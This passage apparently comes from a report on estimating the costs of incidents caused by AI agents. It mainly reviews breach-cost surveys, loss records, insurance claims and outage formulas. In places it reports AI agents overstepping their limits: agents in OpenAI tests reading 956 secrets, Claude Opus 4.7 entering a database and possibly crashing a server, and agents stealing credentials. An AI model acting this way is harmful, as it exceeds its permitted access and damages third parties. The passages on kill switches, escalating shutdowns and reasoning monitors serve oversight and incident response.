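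The difficulty of ending an incident is hard to measure in money. Stix and colleagues found the cost of persistence so hard to calculate that they gave each of their scenarios the same dollar figure for persistence as for severity. For estimating costs, it would help more to record the dates when the last agent stopped and when the victim cancelled the last stolen credential. A different kind of spending ends on each date, and surveys of breached firms suggest that slower detection is associated with higher costs.

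### Automatic cut-offs and escalating measures

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which stop a system when it passes a set limit and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading during a crash, and nuclear reactors have a similar emergency shutdown. Within an organisation, a circuit-breaker could be an automatic kill switch or a limit on how quickly agents can act without approval. He argues that if the breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

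One proposal for stopping a system that works against its operators uses measures that become more severe in stages. The mildest, such as closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, affect one data centre at most. The next stage is to shut down cloud regions or parts of the network. The most extreme is to cut off power and other critical infrastructure, which could itself harm billions of people, so it is meant only for threats to humanity as a whole. Only the mildest stage seems proportionate to anything that has happened so far.

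His most useful advice for smaller incidents is to keep containment in place until the threat has been neutralised. He warns that containment only halts the damage, and that lifting it too early lets the damage start again. That is close to what happened on July 7, when OpenAI resumed its tests with a clean server but the same model. He suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" until someone has confirmed that the threat is gone. OpenAI could have first run a few agents on the new server and watched what they did, although agents that took days to misbehave might have passed such a trial.

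OpenAI has since changed its procedure for when staff are unsure whether an alert is real. Its monitors of agents' reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools to stop every run of a given test or agent at once, and to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

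Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, where they previously needed one to stop it. If responders had applied the 30-minute rule to the alert at 12:03 on July 19, they would have paused the tests by about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. They might have needed longer, because the alert was about unusual account activity and they first had to work out which test was causing it.

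If an automatic cut-off stops a hundred harmless runs for every dangerous one, staff will be tempted to raise its limits or ignore it. It also protects only against agents that the operator can see and control. A victim still needs a quick way to reach an unknown operator, and must cancel its stolen credentials even after the last agent has stopped.

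## Breach costs estimated by surveying victims

Victims of AI agents have not published their costs, so estimates usually use an average from the Cost of a Data Breach study instead. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, has interviewed staff at breached organisations for the study since 2005. IBM, which sells security software and services, sponsors the study and publishes the results. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at \$4.99 million.

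### How the study reaches its average

Ponemon first recruits organisations that had a breach in the twelve months to February. A breach here means any event that may have put confidential records at risk. Ponemon looks for organisations that resemble earlier samples in industry, headcount, location and size of breach, rather than drawing them at random.

The researchers then interview people who know about the breach and what it cost, such as executives, finance heads and IT staff. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) is based on 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations, or about six at each. The interviewers work through a fixed list of activities. For each type of cost, respondents mark a position on a number line instead of giving an exact sum, which protects confidentiality and persuades more firms to take part. They also separately estimate indirect costs, such as the time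 of the firm's own investigators and the value of lost customers.

The researchers check the answers for consistency and sort the costs into four groups.

| Cost group | What it includes | 2025 mean | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Forensic work, audits, crisis management, reports to the board | \$1.47 million | 33% |
| Lost business | Revenue lost during downtime, lost customers, damaged reputation | \$1.38 million | 31% |
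| Post-breach response | Help desks, credit monitoring, new accounts, lawyers, discounts, fines | \$1.20 million | 27% |
| Notification | Letters and calls to people affected, dealings with regulators | \$0.39 million | 9% |
| Total | | \$4.44 million | 100% |

The list has no explicit item for rebuilding servers or replacing a firm's own keys, although these tasks made up much of the known work after the Hugging Face breach. Respondents may have included this work under another heading. The study also leaves out most external costs, because it covers only what the breached firms said they spent. Firms pass some of that spending on to customers. In the 2025 edition, 45 per cent of firms said the breach had led them to raise prices.

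Finally, Ponemon averages the firms' totals. Weighting each country's 2025 mean by its share of the sample gives the published figure of \$4.44 million, so Ponemon seems to weight every firm equally. The global mean therefore depends on how many firms Ponemon recruits from each country. US firms made up 11 per cent of the 2025 sample and averaged \$10.22 million, while the rest averaged about \$3.7 million. If a quarter of the firms had been American, the global mean would have been about \$5.4 million.

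Ponemon excludes very small and very large breaches. Breaches in the 2025 sample ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 compromised records. According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), those in the 2026 sample ranged from 2,590 to 115,380. The database of 433 users that Claude Opus 4.7 entered would have been too small to include.

### The 2026 figures

The 2026 edition of IBM's report covers breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. The global mean cost of a breach rose by 12 per cent, and Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the US mean as \$11.5 million.

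SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the combined cost of detection and escalation and lost business at \$3.18 million, about 64 per cent of the total and the same share as in 2025. The other two groups made up the remaining \$1.81 million, up from \$1.59 million. SecureWorld reports that post-breach response grew fastest.

Security Management's article misreports the global average cost of a breach as \$6 million, which is the mean for breaches in which the attackers used AI.

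### What the study says about AI

IBM reports on three kinds of breach that involve AI. In the first, someone attacks a firm's AI models or applications. In the second, attackers use AI, for example to write phishing emails or imitate a manager's voice. The third involves shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. A breach can be of more than one kind.

| Category | 2025 share | 2025 mean cost | 2026 share | 2026 mean cost |
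|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a firm's AI | 13% of organisations | \$4.46 million | 21% | \$6.07 million for model inversion, \$5.89 million for prompt injection |
| Attackers using AI | 16% of breaches | \$4.49 million | About 25% of malicious breaches | \$6 million |
| Shadow AI | 20% of organisations | \$4.63 million | 43% | \$5.39 million |

Prompt injection and model inversion, which reconstructs a model's training data from its outputs, were the two most expensive types of attack on AI in 2026, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Their mean costs therefore overstate the cost of a typical attack on AI.

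In 2025, breaches in which attackers used AI cost almost the same as other breaches. In 2026 they cost an average of \$6 million, about \$1 million more than the breaches they were compared with, but the sources disagree about which breaches those were. IBM (2026) compares the figure with the mean for all breaches, whereas Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026) compares it with malicious attacks that did not use AI. Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's simulated attacks on clients, told IT Brew that attackers with AI were "very likely" getting further into organisations and taking more data. This is a plausible guess, but IT Brew's *AI powers a 12% YOY increase in data breach costs* (2026) reports no measurement to support it.

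IBM also says that AI-driven attacks rose by 56 per cent, which matches a rise from 16 to 25 per cent. But the 16 per cent was a share of all breaches, and IBM describes the 25 per cent as a share of malicious ones. Malicious attacks caused 51 per cent of breaches in the 2025 edition. If the proportion was similar in 2026, 25 per cent of malicious breaches would be about 13 per cent of all breaches, which would be a fall. IBM may have calculated both shares the same way and described them differently, but until that is clear, the 56 per cent is weak evidence of a trend.

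The 2025 edition divides the root causes of breaches into malicious or criminal attacks, human error and IT failure. A break-in by an AI agent acting on its own doesn't fit any of these well. Hugging Face, which at first did not know whose agents had attacked it, would probably have reported a malicious attack by someone using AI. A firm whose own agent leaked its files might report an IT failure or a human error. It might also report shadow AI, but only if nobody had approved the agent.

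The closest category to loss of control with a published cost may be "system error". Breaches with this initial cause averaged \$3.61 million in 2025, the lowest of the nine causes that IBM lists. This average would be the wrong estimate for an agent that steals credentials and looks for more systems to enter, because system errors don't usually involve that.

The 2026 sample also predates most of the known incidents. Anthropic's January 2026 case falls within the study period, but Anthropic found it only after IBM published the report.

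### Longer breaches cost more

Organisations in the 2026 edition took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, 247 in total. Breaches that took less than 200 days to identify and contain cost \$4.32 million on average, and those that took longer cost \$5.65 million. The 2025 averages were \$3.87 million and \$5.01 million, so the longer breaches cost roughly 30 per cent more in both years.

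In each edition, the overall mean is halfway between the two groups' means. This implies that about half the organisations took less than 200 days, and that some very slow cases raised the average to 247 days.

IBM also expresses the 2026 mean as \$1,100 an hour, which is roughly \$4.99 million divided by the hours in the 183 days before identification. Using the full 247 days gives about \$840 an hour. Neither rate is good for estimating the cost of a shorter or longer breach, since a firm spends little on a breach it hasn't noticed, and the costs of lawyers and notification letters aren't spread evenly over time.

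### A curve fitted to the 2018 edition

Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, proposed a formula for how the cost of a breach grows with time. They worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and wanted a way to compare security tools in dollars. Their formula is

$$f(t) = 4.25\,\exp\left(-\frac{12007.3}{t^2}\right)$$

where $f$ is the cost in millions of dollars and $t$ is the number of days until someone has discovered and contained the breach. The exponent has to be a pure number, so the constant 12,007.3 is in days squared. Anyone measuring $t$ in hours would have to multiply it by 576.

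For a breach that lasts 100 days, $12007.3/100^2$ is 1.201. The exponential of −1.201 is 0.301, so the cost is 4.25 × 0.301, or \$1.28 million. At 247 days, the average in the 2026 edition, the exponent is −0.197 and the cost is \$3.49 million, about \$2.2 million more. The curve is S-shaped and rises fastest around day 89. This shape reflects the idea that intruders do little harm while looking around, much more while they spread and steal data, and little again once they have what they want.

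The curve is less precise than it looks, because Iannacone and Bridges had no data on individual firms and fitted it to three averages from Ponemon's 2018 edition. Firms took an average of 197 days to identify a breach. Breaches they then contained within 30 days cost an average of \$3.09 million, and those that took longer cost an average of \$4.25 million. Iannacone and Bridges used \$4.25 million as the maximum that the curve approaches, and chose the constant so that the curve would average \$3.09 million between day 197 and day 227.

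The constant seems to be slightly wrong. With 12,007.3, the curve averages \$3.25 million over those 30 days. A constant of about 14,270 matches the \$3.09 million, and the corrected curve gives \$1.02 million at 100 days and \$3.36 million at 247 days.

A bigger problem is that the averages don't cover costs before day 197, so the result for 100 days comes from the assumed shape of the curve. At 30 days, the formula gives a cost of about \$7. For the two and a half days that agents spent inside Hugging Face, it gives effectively zero, although the company had to hire forensic experts and rebuild infrastructure. The curve also can't exceed \$4.25 million, because it treats the average of the expensive group as a ceiling. It is a reasonable approximation for comparing two security tools, which is what Iannacone and Bridges wanted, but it isn't suitable for estimating the cost of a fast intrusion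 by AI agents.

### Does delay cause the cost?

SecureWorld attributes the cost difference in the 200-day comparison "almost entirely" to how fast an organisation found and closed the gap. The study can't show this because it compares different firms, and the slow ones may have had worse breaches to begin with. An intruder who has reached fifty systems takes longer to remove than one who has reached two, and would cost the victim more even if the victim worked at the same speed.

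How data is stored is one such hidden factor in the 2025 edition. Breaches of data spread across several kinds of storage, such as a public cloud and a firm's own servers, took 276 days and cost \$5.05 million. Breaches of data held only on a firm's own premises took 217 days and cost \$4.01 million. Spreading data across several kinds of storage could plausibly cause both the delay and the expense, in which case a faster response would save less than the gap between the groups suggests.

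Some of the effect is surely real, since an intruder with more time can steal more. Estimating it would require data on individual firms, adjusted for the type and size of each breach. IBM, which sells AI and automation tools for security, claims that using them extensively saves \$1.93 million per breach. This claim has the same problem, because firms that can afford the tools may differ in other ways.

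### Criticisms and the authors' replies

IBM lists most of the standard objections to the study among the limitations in its 2025 edition. The sample is not random. IBM calls it "representative" but "nonstatistical", and says margins of error and confidence intervals can't be applied to the results. Ponemon did not test whether the firms that declined to take part had different costs. IBM believes the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security or privacy programmes. It is unclear whether this makes the mean too high or too low, because such firms may limit the damage better but may also keep better track of what they spend.

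Ponemon says it recruits firms with similar characteristics each year. This helps with comparisons over time, but the firms themselves are different each year, so the mean can change because the sample did. As a rough guide, if the standard deviation of the costs equalled their mean, the uncertainty on the change from 2025 to 2026 would be about \$0.53 million either way, even with random samples. The reported rise was \$0.55 million, or 12 per cent. That rise, and the 9 per cent fall the year before, could therefore be mostly noise.

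Figures for single countries are much less precise. IBM (2026) based its results for the Benelux countries on 34 organisations, whose mean breach cost was \$7.37 million. Under the same assumption, the 95 per cent range would run from about \$4.9 million to \$9.8 million.

Another objection is that the costs are people's estimates, often made before recovery is complete. In the 2025 edition, 65 per cent of organisations had not fully recovered from the breach. IBM accepts that respondents may give inaccurate or untruthful answers, and that extrapolating costs may introduce bias. It responds that the researchers check each set of answers and interview several people at each organisation, which is the study's unit of analysis. Interviewing several people makes it more likely that someone will remember an invoice, but they may all be guessing at the value of lost customers.

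IBM also publishes means without medians, so a reader can't tell what a typical firm paid. Its list of limitations doesn't mention this. Leaving out very large breaches makes the mean more stable and closer to the cost of an ordinary breach, but less useful for estimating total losses. Adding one \$1 billion breach to the 2026 sample would have raised the mean from \$4.99 million to about \$6.6 million. Records of actual losses are a better source for the largest losses because they include such breaches.

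### Cost per record

The 2025 edition also gives a cost for each compromised record: \$160 for customers' personal information, \$168 for employees' and \$178 for intellectual property. Multiplying these figures by the number of records may not be reliable for every breach. For ten million customer records, it would give a cost of \$1.6 billion.

IBM says that using its average cost per record to estimate the cost of much larger breaches is not consistent with its research, because no breach in the sample involved more than about 113,000 records. Many costs don't grow in proportion to the number of records. A firm needs one forensic investigation whether it has lost ten thousand records or ten million, so the cost per record should fall as breaches get larger.

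Multiplying a cost per record by the number of records can also give a poor estimate for small breaches. For the 433 users in the database that Opus 4.7 entered, the estimate would be about \$69,000, which might not cover the investigation. The number of records is also a poor measure of cost when mainly credentials are stolen, since a key to a production system may count as one record or none.

Iannacone and Bridges used the 2018 figure of \$148 per record to score a contest between intrusion detectors, valuing a virtual machine with 100 files at \$14,800. They acknowledged that a figure for stolen customer data might not suit a company's internal files. This hardly affected the contest, because the same value applied to every entrant, but it would matter when estimating the cost of a real breach.

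### A vendor's survey of AI incidents

Some security companies survey firms about AI incidents. WitnessAI, which sells tools for monitoring how companies use AI, surveyed 300 decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. *AI security incidents cost large firms millions, study finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 43 per cent said AI incidents had cost their organisation \$2 million or more in the past year.

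If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, which is acceptable. It is unclear what they were counting, which is a more serious problem. The survey asked about "AI-related" incidents, some of them operational rather than security problems, so the total could include an employee pasting secrets into a chatbot, a criminal's deepfake and an agent deleting files. Lagonsin doesn't describe how the respondents arrived at their figures. Only 46 per cent said their chief financial officer actively modelled the risks and returns of AI, so many of the answers were probably rough guesses.

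The answers are also hard to reconcile. Only 21 per cent said that their most significant incident had cost \$1 million or more. If the answers are accurate, at least 22 per cent of respondents lost \$2 million or more in a year without any single incident reaching \$1 million, which would take at least three incidents each. That is possible, but it would mean that costly AI incidents are routine at large companies, and a seller of monitoring tools benefits if readers believe this.

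The survey asked about a rogue AI agent only as a hypothetical. If an agent exposed sensitive company or customer data, 36 per cent of respondents thought penalties could put 3 to 5 per cent of annual revenue at risk. That would be \$30 million to \$50 million for a company with \$1 billion in revenue, but it is a guess about a possible fine, not an amount any company has paid.

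## Breach costs estimated from recorded losses

Researchers can estimate breach costs by adding up documented losses instead of surveying victims. These losses include insurance payouts, court settlements, fines and the costs that companies report to financial regulators. The records cover the very large breaches that IBM's survey leaves out, but they omit undocumented costs and unreported incidents.

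### A typical cost of \$200,000

The best-known study of this kind, published in 2016 by Sasha Romanosky of the research organisation RAND, used a private dataset from Advisen, a company that collected information on corporate losses. Its abstract, quoted in Schneier's *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* (2016), describes a sample of over 12,000 data breaches, security incidents, privacy violations and phishing crimes. These events took place between 2004 and 2015, according to NetDiligence's *Data Breach Costs* (2015), an interview with Romanosky.

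RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) puts the cost of a typical breach at about \$200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year. Most events cost less than 0.4 per cent of the company's annual revenue. RAND suggests this may be why companies don't spend more on security.

The \$200,000 figure is close to a median, while the \$3.5 million per breach in the Ponemon Institute's 2014 survey is a mean. This difference explains the apparent contradiction that Insurance Journal (2016) pointed out. CISA's *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a US government review of cost studies, reports that Romanosky's 602 data breaches had a median cost of \$170,000 and a mean of \$5.87 million, which is higher than Ponemon's mean.

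According to the review, Romanosky had cost figures for only 921 events, about one in 13 of those in the dataset. If costs are more likely to become public when there is a lawsuit or a large fine, even his median may overstate the cost of an ordinary incident.

### Ten losses

An invented example shows how the median and mean can be so far apart. Suppose ten firms suffer breaches that cost \$30,000, \$50,000, \$90,000, \$130,000, \$180,000, \$220,000, \$400,000, \$900,000, \$3 million and \$45 million. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth losses, at \$200,000. The losses add up to \$50 million, so the mean is \$5 million, 25 times the median. One firm bears 90 per cent of the total, and without it the mean would be about \$556,000.

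Small samples usually miss such a loss. If a researcher picks three of the ten firms at random, the sample has a 70 per cent chance of leaving out the \$45 million breach. The mean of the three would then be at most \$1.43 million, less than a third of the true mean.

CISA concludes that the mean represents cyber losses poorly because extreme values strongly affect it. That is right for estimating what a breach will probably cost one firm, but estimating total yearly losses still requires the mean, however uncertain it is.

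A few huge losses explain only part of the gap between Romanosky's typical cost and the survey means. IBM's mean for 2026 is \$4.99 million even though its sample has no very large breaches. Its figure is probably higher partly because the survey covers bigger firms. eWeek's *RAND Insurance Payout Study Hints at Smaller Average Data Breaches* reports that the median company in Ponemon's data had between 5,000 and 10,000 employees. Romanosky also counted only documented costs and left out damage to a firm's reputation, which Ponemon asks about.

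### Newer records

The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, uses the successor to Advisen's dataset, which now contains over 150,000 incidents. Its *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) finds that losses between 2015 and 2024 had a median of \$603,000 and a mean of \$14 million, in 2024 dollars. Five per cent of losses exceeded \$32 million. Because the data come from the same source as Romanosky's, the study updates his findings but does not independently check them.

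A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, describes these figures fairly well. The width of the curve, $\sigma$, follows from the ratio of the mean to the median:

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{14}{0.603}} \approx 2.5$$

With this width, 5 per cent of losses should exceed about \$37 million, close to the recorded \$32 million. Only about one loss in ten would exceed the mean, and the costliest 5 per cent would make up about 80 per cent of the total.

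An earlier Cyentia study examined the 103 largest incidents since 2015. Cybersecurity Dive reports that their median cost was \$47 million and that 28 per cent cost more than \$100 million. Five companies each lost more than \$1 billion: Facebook, Experian, Equifax, Merck and FedEx.

Insurance claims are a separate source. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* analyses 69,683 US cyber insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon Business study finds median breach costs have nearly doubled since 2019*, the median cost rose 80 per cent, from \$61,000 in 2019 to \$110,000 in 2024, while consumer prices rose about 23 per cent. Only 38,181 of the claims (55 per cent) have a recorded payout. If the other claims cost insurers nothing and the median leaves them out, a typical claim costs much less than \$110,000. However, a payout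 normally excludes the part of the loss that the policyholder bears.

NetDiligence also publishes studies of insurance claims. The table compares its 2019 figures with those from the Advisen data. All rows except the last come from CISA's review.

| Data | Median | Mean | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky, data breaches (2016) | \$170,000 | \$5.87 million | 35 |
| NetDiligence, small and medium-sized firms (2019) | \$48,000 | \$178,000 | 4 |
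| NetDiligence, large firms (2019) | \$1 million | \$5.55 million | 6 |
| Cyentia, all events (2020) | \$196,000 | \$19.1 million | 97 |
| Cyentia, all events (2025) | \$603,000 | \$14 million | 23 |

The claims have lower ratios partly because NetDiligence separates large firms from small ones. Insurance policies also have limits, so a billion-dollar loss could not appear in full. The largest claim in NetDiligence's 2019 study was \$80 million. Even so, the 78 claims from large firms made up 55 per cent of the money but under 4 per cent of all claims.

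### The kind of incident matters

Cyentia put the median loss in 2024 at \$1.3 million for intrusions into a firm's systems and \$3.2 million for ransomware, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. The median was \$6,900 for accidental disclosure and misuse by insiders.

Estimating the cost of an AI incident from these records depends heavily on how the incident is classified. An agent breaking into another company resembles an intrusion, while a coding assistant sending passwords to an outside service resembles an accidental disclosure. The median loss differs by a factor of nearly 190 between these two categories.

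The trend over time is also hard to interpret. The Cyentia Institute estimates that the median loss rose from \$190,000 in 2008 to \$2.9 million in 2024, which is almost five times its median for the whole decade. Over the same period, the amount exceeded by the costliest 10% of intrusions fell from \$221 million to \$7.4 million. Estimates for recent years may change as more cases and court settlements become public.

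### Adjusting for records and firm size

A firm's size and the number of records it lost affect the cost, but not in simple proportion. Researchers often allow for this with a regression on logarithms:

$$\ln C = a + b\,\ln R + c\,\ln S$$

Here $C$ is the cost, $R$ is the number of records and $S$ is the firm's annual revenue. The data determine $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $b$ is below 1, the cost per record falls as breaches get larger. Romanosky fitted a model of this kind that also included the firm's industry, whether it had suffered earlier incidents, whether the breach was deliberate, and the likelihood of a lawsuit.

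The simplest model estimates the cost of a breach from the number of records alone. Jay Jacobs fitted one for Cyentia's 2020 study, and it gives a cost of \$448 million for a breach of 10 million records, or about \$45 a record. Multiplying the number of records by IBM's cost per record would give more than three times as much.

The effect of firm size can be roughly estimated from Cyentia's medians, which are \$357,000 for firms with revenue below \$100 million and \$2.2 million for those above \$10 billion. Suppose that revenues of \$50 million and \$20 billion are typical of the two groups. Revenue is then 400 times higher in the second group but the median loss only 6.2 times higher, so

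$$c \approx \frac{\ln 6.2}{\ln 400} \approx 0.30$$

For a firm with revenue of \$1 billion, 20 times that of the smaller firm, the predicted median loss is \$357,000 × 20<sup>0.30</sup>, or about \$880,000. This is plausible because it falls between Cyentia's medians for the revenue groups just below and just above \$1 billion, which are \$467,000 and \$1.8 million. However, the prediction comes from a line through two points, and it doesn't separate the effect of revenue from the effect of the number of records, which is usually higher at large firms.

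Firm size matters even more for the worst losses. The largest 5 per cent of losses exceed \$9.1 million at the smallest firms and \$266 million at the largest, a 29-fold difference.

### What breaches cost the people whose data leaked

Company records leave out most of the harm to customers. In *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026), Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu of the University of Michigan tried to estimate part of that harm, the cost of identity theft. They combined a list of US breaches with six rounds of a national crime survey, which included 41,091 victims of identity theft between 2008 and 2021.

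They first estimated the cost to each victim by adding up stolen money that was never recovered, legal fees, healthcare, and time spent sorting out the problem, valued at the average wage. The average cost per victim fell from \$1,110 in 2008 to \$244 in 2018, in 2021 dollars. They attribute much of the fall to chip cards and better fraud detection, though a 2016 redesign of the survey may also have contributed.

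Linking thefts to breaches was harder, because most victims don't know how a thief got their data. Alkarmi and colleagues identified 19 occasions when at least 10 million records leaked. For each, they compared the monthly number of identity thefts in the six months before the breach with the number in a six-month period afterwards. Victims take time to notice a theft, so the researchers tried delays of zero to eight months between the breach and the start of the later period. They found a statistically significant increase with a delay of one or two months, but none after months without such a breach.

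One of their cases is the breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company, which exposed the data of about 147 million people in 2017. The number of victims rose by 179,889 a month. Over six months, at \$244.40 each, that gives

$$179{,}889 \times 6 \times 244.40 \approx 263.8 \text{ million dollars}$$

Alkarmi and colleagues call this a lower bound because it includes only the first wave of thefts. Their upper bound of \$1.72 billion includes thefts until the end of 2021 and assumes that stolen records lose 20 per cent of their usefulness to criminals each month. Equifax's settlement was capped at \$700 million, which is between the two bounds.

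The true cost could be below the lower bound, because the lower bound attributes the whole increase to Equifax. Some of the increase may be seasonal, since the later period started in November and included Christmas shopping, while the earlier one ran from March to August. The survey also didn't cover every month, and the researchers filled the gaps by interpolation. The upper bound is even less reliable. For a 2009 breach at Heartland Payment Systems, the same method projects 172 million victims from 130 million records, which is possible only if thieves used many records more than once.

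Identity theft also depends on the data reaching someone who will misuse it. If an AI agent reads customer records while looking for test answers and nobody else obtains the records, the cost of identity theft is zero, but the breached firm still has to investigate and notify its customers.

### Share prices

Another way to estimate a cost is to see how far a company's share price falls when it announces a breach. Researchers estimate the return that the shares would have earned without the news, usually from how they normally move with the market, and subtract it from the actual return. Adding up these differences over a few days gives the cumulative abnormal return:

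$$\text{CAR} = \sum_t \left(R_t - \hat R_t\right)$$

where $R_t$ is the actual return on day $t$ and $\hat R_t$ is the expected one. For example, if a company worth \$10 billion falls by 1 per cent over three days when it should have risen by 1 per cent, its abnormal return is −2 per cent and the estimated loss is \$200 million.

Estimates based on share prices include costs that don't appear on invoices, such as the customers that investors expect the company to lose. But they measure investors' expectations over a few days, and prices may recover once the initial alarm passes. Other news in the same week can move the price by far more than a breach would. An attack that worries investors about a whole industry lowers the prices that researchers use for comparison, which hides some of the effect. Such an attack also makes results for similar firms less independent than standard tests assume,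 so the estimates look more certain than they are.

Share prices also leave out harm to customers and other firms unless the company is likely to have to pay for it. The method doesn't work for companies without publicly traded shares, such as Hugging Face at the time of the July breach.

### Yearly totals for cybercrime

Estimates of the worldwide cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, reviews 27 estimates and gives its own estimate of about \$500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from \$100 billion to \$1 trillion.

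About \$200 billion of this is what businesses and public bodies lose to criminals and spend on responding. It comes from a UK government survey of 2,180 businesses, in which 43 per cent had experienced a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16 per cent had suffered some harm, and their worst incident cost an average of £8,260. This works out at about \$726 for every business in the country. Lukosiute and colleagues then scaled it up:

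$$726 \times 3 \times 1.4\text{ million} \times 1.8 \times 32 \approx 176 \text{ billion dollars}$$

The 3 is their guess at how many times more all incidents cost together than the worst one alone. The 1.4 million is the number of UK businesses with employees, the 1.8 adds the public sector, and the 32 scales the estimate from the UK economy to the world's. The UK government warns against extrapolating its cost data in this way. The survey also obtained costs from fewer than 80 large businesses, so it could easily have missed the rare, very costly incidents in the heavy tail.

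Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that individuals lose another \$200 billion or so, based on a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults. The survey asked about six types of cybercrime, which then made up about 30 per cent of the relevant complaints to the FBI, so they scaled up the losses to account for the rest. By 2024, that share had fallen to 14 per cent. Using the 2024 share would more than double the estimate for individuals, to about \$440 billion, and raise the total to roughly \$740 billion.

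The remaining \$100 billion is spending on prevention. Market researchers estimate that the world spends about \$200 billion a year on cybersecurity. Lukosiute and colleagues assume that half of this is spent on incident response, which they have already counted, so they add only the other half.

The total excludes income lost during outages, stolen intellectual property, damage to reputations, psychological harm and harm to national security. This is one reason it is far below the \$9.5 trillion that Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing company, predicted cybercrime would cost in 2024. Cybersecurity Ventures includes lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and reputational harm in its definition, but these would have to cost about 18 times as much as everything Lukosiute and colleagues counted to explain the whole difference. Lukosiute and colleagues list the prediction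 among those with no published method, so readers cannot check how much of the gap comes from the definition.

Totals in the trillions can also result from treating possible losses as actual losses. Three models in a 2018 RAND report give totals of \$799 billion, \$10.1 trillion and \$22.5 trillion. The model with the highest total takes the share of revenue that victims lost in about 900 incidents from Advisen's data and applies it to entire industries. This amounts to assuming that every firm has an incident as bad as those in the database. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that \$22.5 trillion would be about 22 per cent of the world's economic output. They consider the three models useful for imagining a worst case, but not for estimating actual losses.

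None of these totals gives the cost of an average break-in. Even in the GovAI estimate, about two-fifths of the total is individuals' losses, mostly from fraud, and a fifth is what firms would spend on prevention even if no one attacked them.

### Losses that never reach the records

Insurance claims leave out firms without cyber insurance, and court records leave out firms that settle quietly with their customers. Many firms don't have to disclose an incident, particularly if no personal data leaked. If an AI agent stole only source code or server keys, the clean-up might therefore be expensive but not appear in any of these sources. The FBI's complaint records are also incomplete. According to the head of its complaint centre, only 10 to 12 per cent of US cybercrime victims in 2016 filed a complaint.

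Losses can also be too recent or too unusual to appear in the records. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) from Resilience, a cyber insurer, found no incurred losses from AI-specific attack methods, such as prompt injection, in the first half of the year. This is some evidence that such losses were still rare among the insurer's customers. However, the period ended before the Hugging Face breach, and before Anthropic told any victims about the break-ins its models had carried out earlier in the year. Insurers may also record some of these losses as ordinary credential theft.

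## Outage costs estimated from interrupted business

The cost of an outage depends on how long the system is down and what people can't do without it. Records of breaches mostly show the cost of dealing with stolen data, which depends on what the intruder took and whose it was. Surnow's *Who Pays?* puts the ransom in the 2021 criminal attack on Colonial Pipeline at \$4.4 million. But the attack also halted, for six days, a pipeline that carried about 45 per cent of the US East Coast's fuel, according to *Cyber security of OT networks* (Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025). Counting stolen records would not help to estimate the loss from that shutdown. AI agents can cause outages too, as Claude Opus 4.7 may have done when a company's server stopped responding.

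### One firm's loss

Insurers use the term business interruption for the income a firm loses while its systems are down, together with its extra expenses. The basic formula is

$$\text{cost} = R \times h \times s - D + E$$

where $R$ is revenue per hour, $h$ is the number of hours down, $s$ is the share of revenue that depends on the system, $D$ is the value of sales the firm recovers later, and $E$ is what it spends on recovery.

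Suppose an online shop normally takes \$50,000 an hour, 80 per cent of it through its website and the rest by phone. If the website fails for 20 hours, the shop misses \$800,000 of sales. Some customers come back later and spend \$240,000, so the shop permanently loses \$560,000 of sales. It also spends \$150,000 on engineers and overtime, which brings the estimated cost of the outage to \$710,000.

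That total is too high, because the shop still has the goods it didn't sell. If goods and delivery use up 60 per cent of the price, the shop has lost only the other 40 per cent, or \$224,000, which would have paid for fixed costs such as rent and salaries and left some profit. With the recovery expense, the outage costs it \$374,000. A better formula therefore multiplies the lost sales by $m$, the share of revenue left after the costs the firm avoids:

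$$\text{cost} = m\,(R \times h \times s - D) + E$$

The choice between revenue and profit matters even more for a large manufacturer. An attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025. A former Land Rover engineer estimated that the company was losing about £5 million a day in profit, based on turnover of £75 million a day, according to Autocar Professional's *Jaguar Land Rover Faces Mounting Costs from Global Cyber Attack, BBC Reports*. The actual loss is somewhere between those two figures, because a stopped factory buys fewer parts but the company still has to pay its staff.

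Surveys give average costs per hour, but these are poor substitutes for a firm's own revenue. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, puts the average for high-impact outages at \$1.85 million an hour, according to Haranas (2026) in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*. That is 37 times what the shop in the example sells in an hour. Splunk also sells monitoring software, and its average is \$15,000 a minute, or \$900,000 an hour, according to ITPro's *$600bn lost every year to downtime as organizations battle hidden costs*.

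### What the insurer pays

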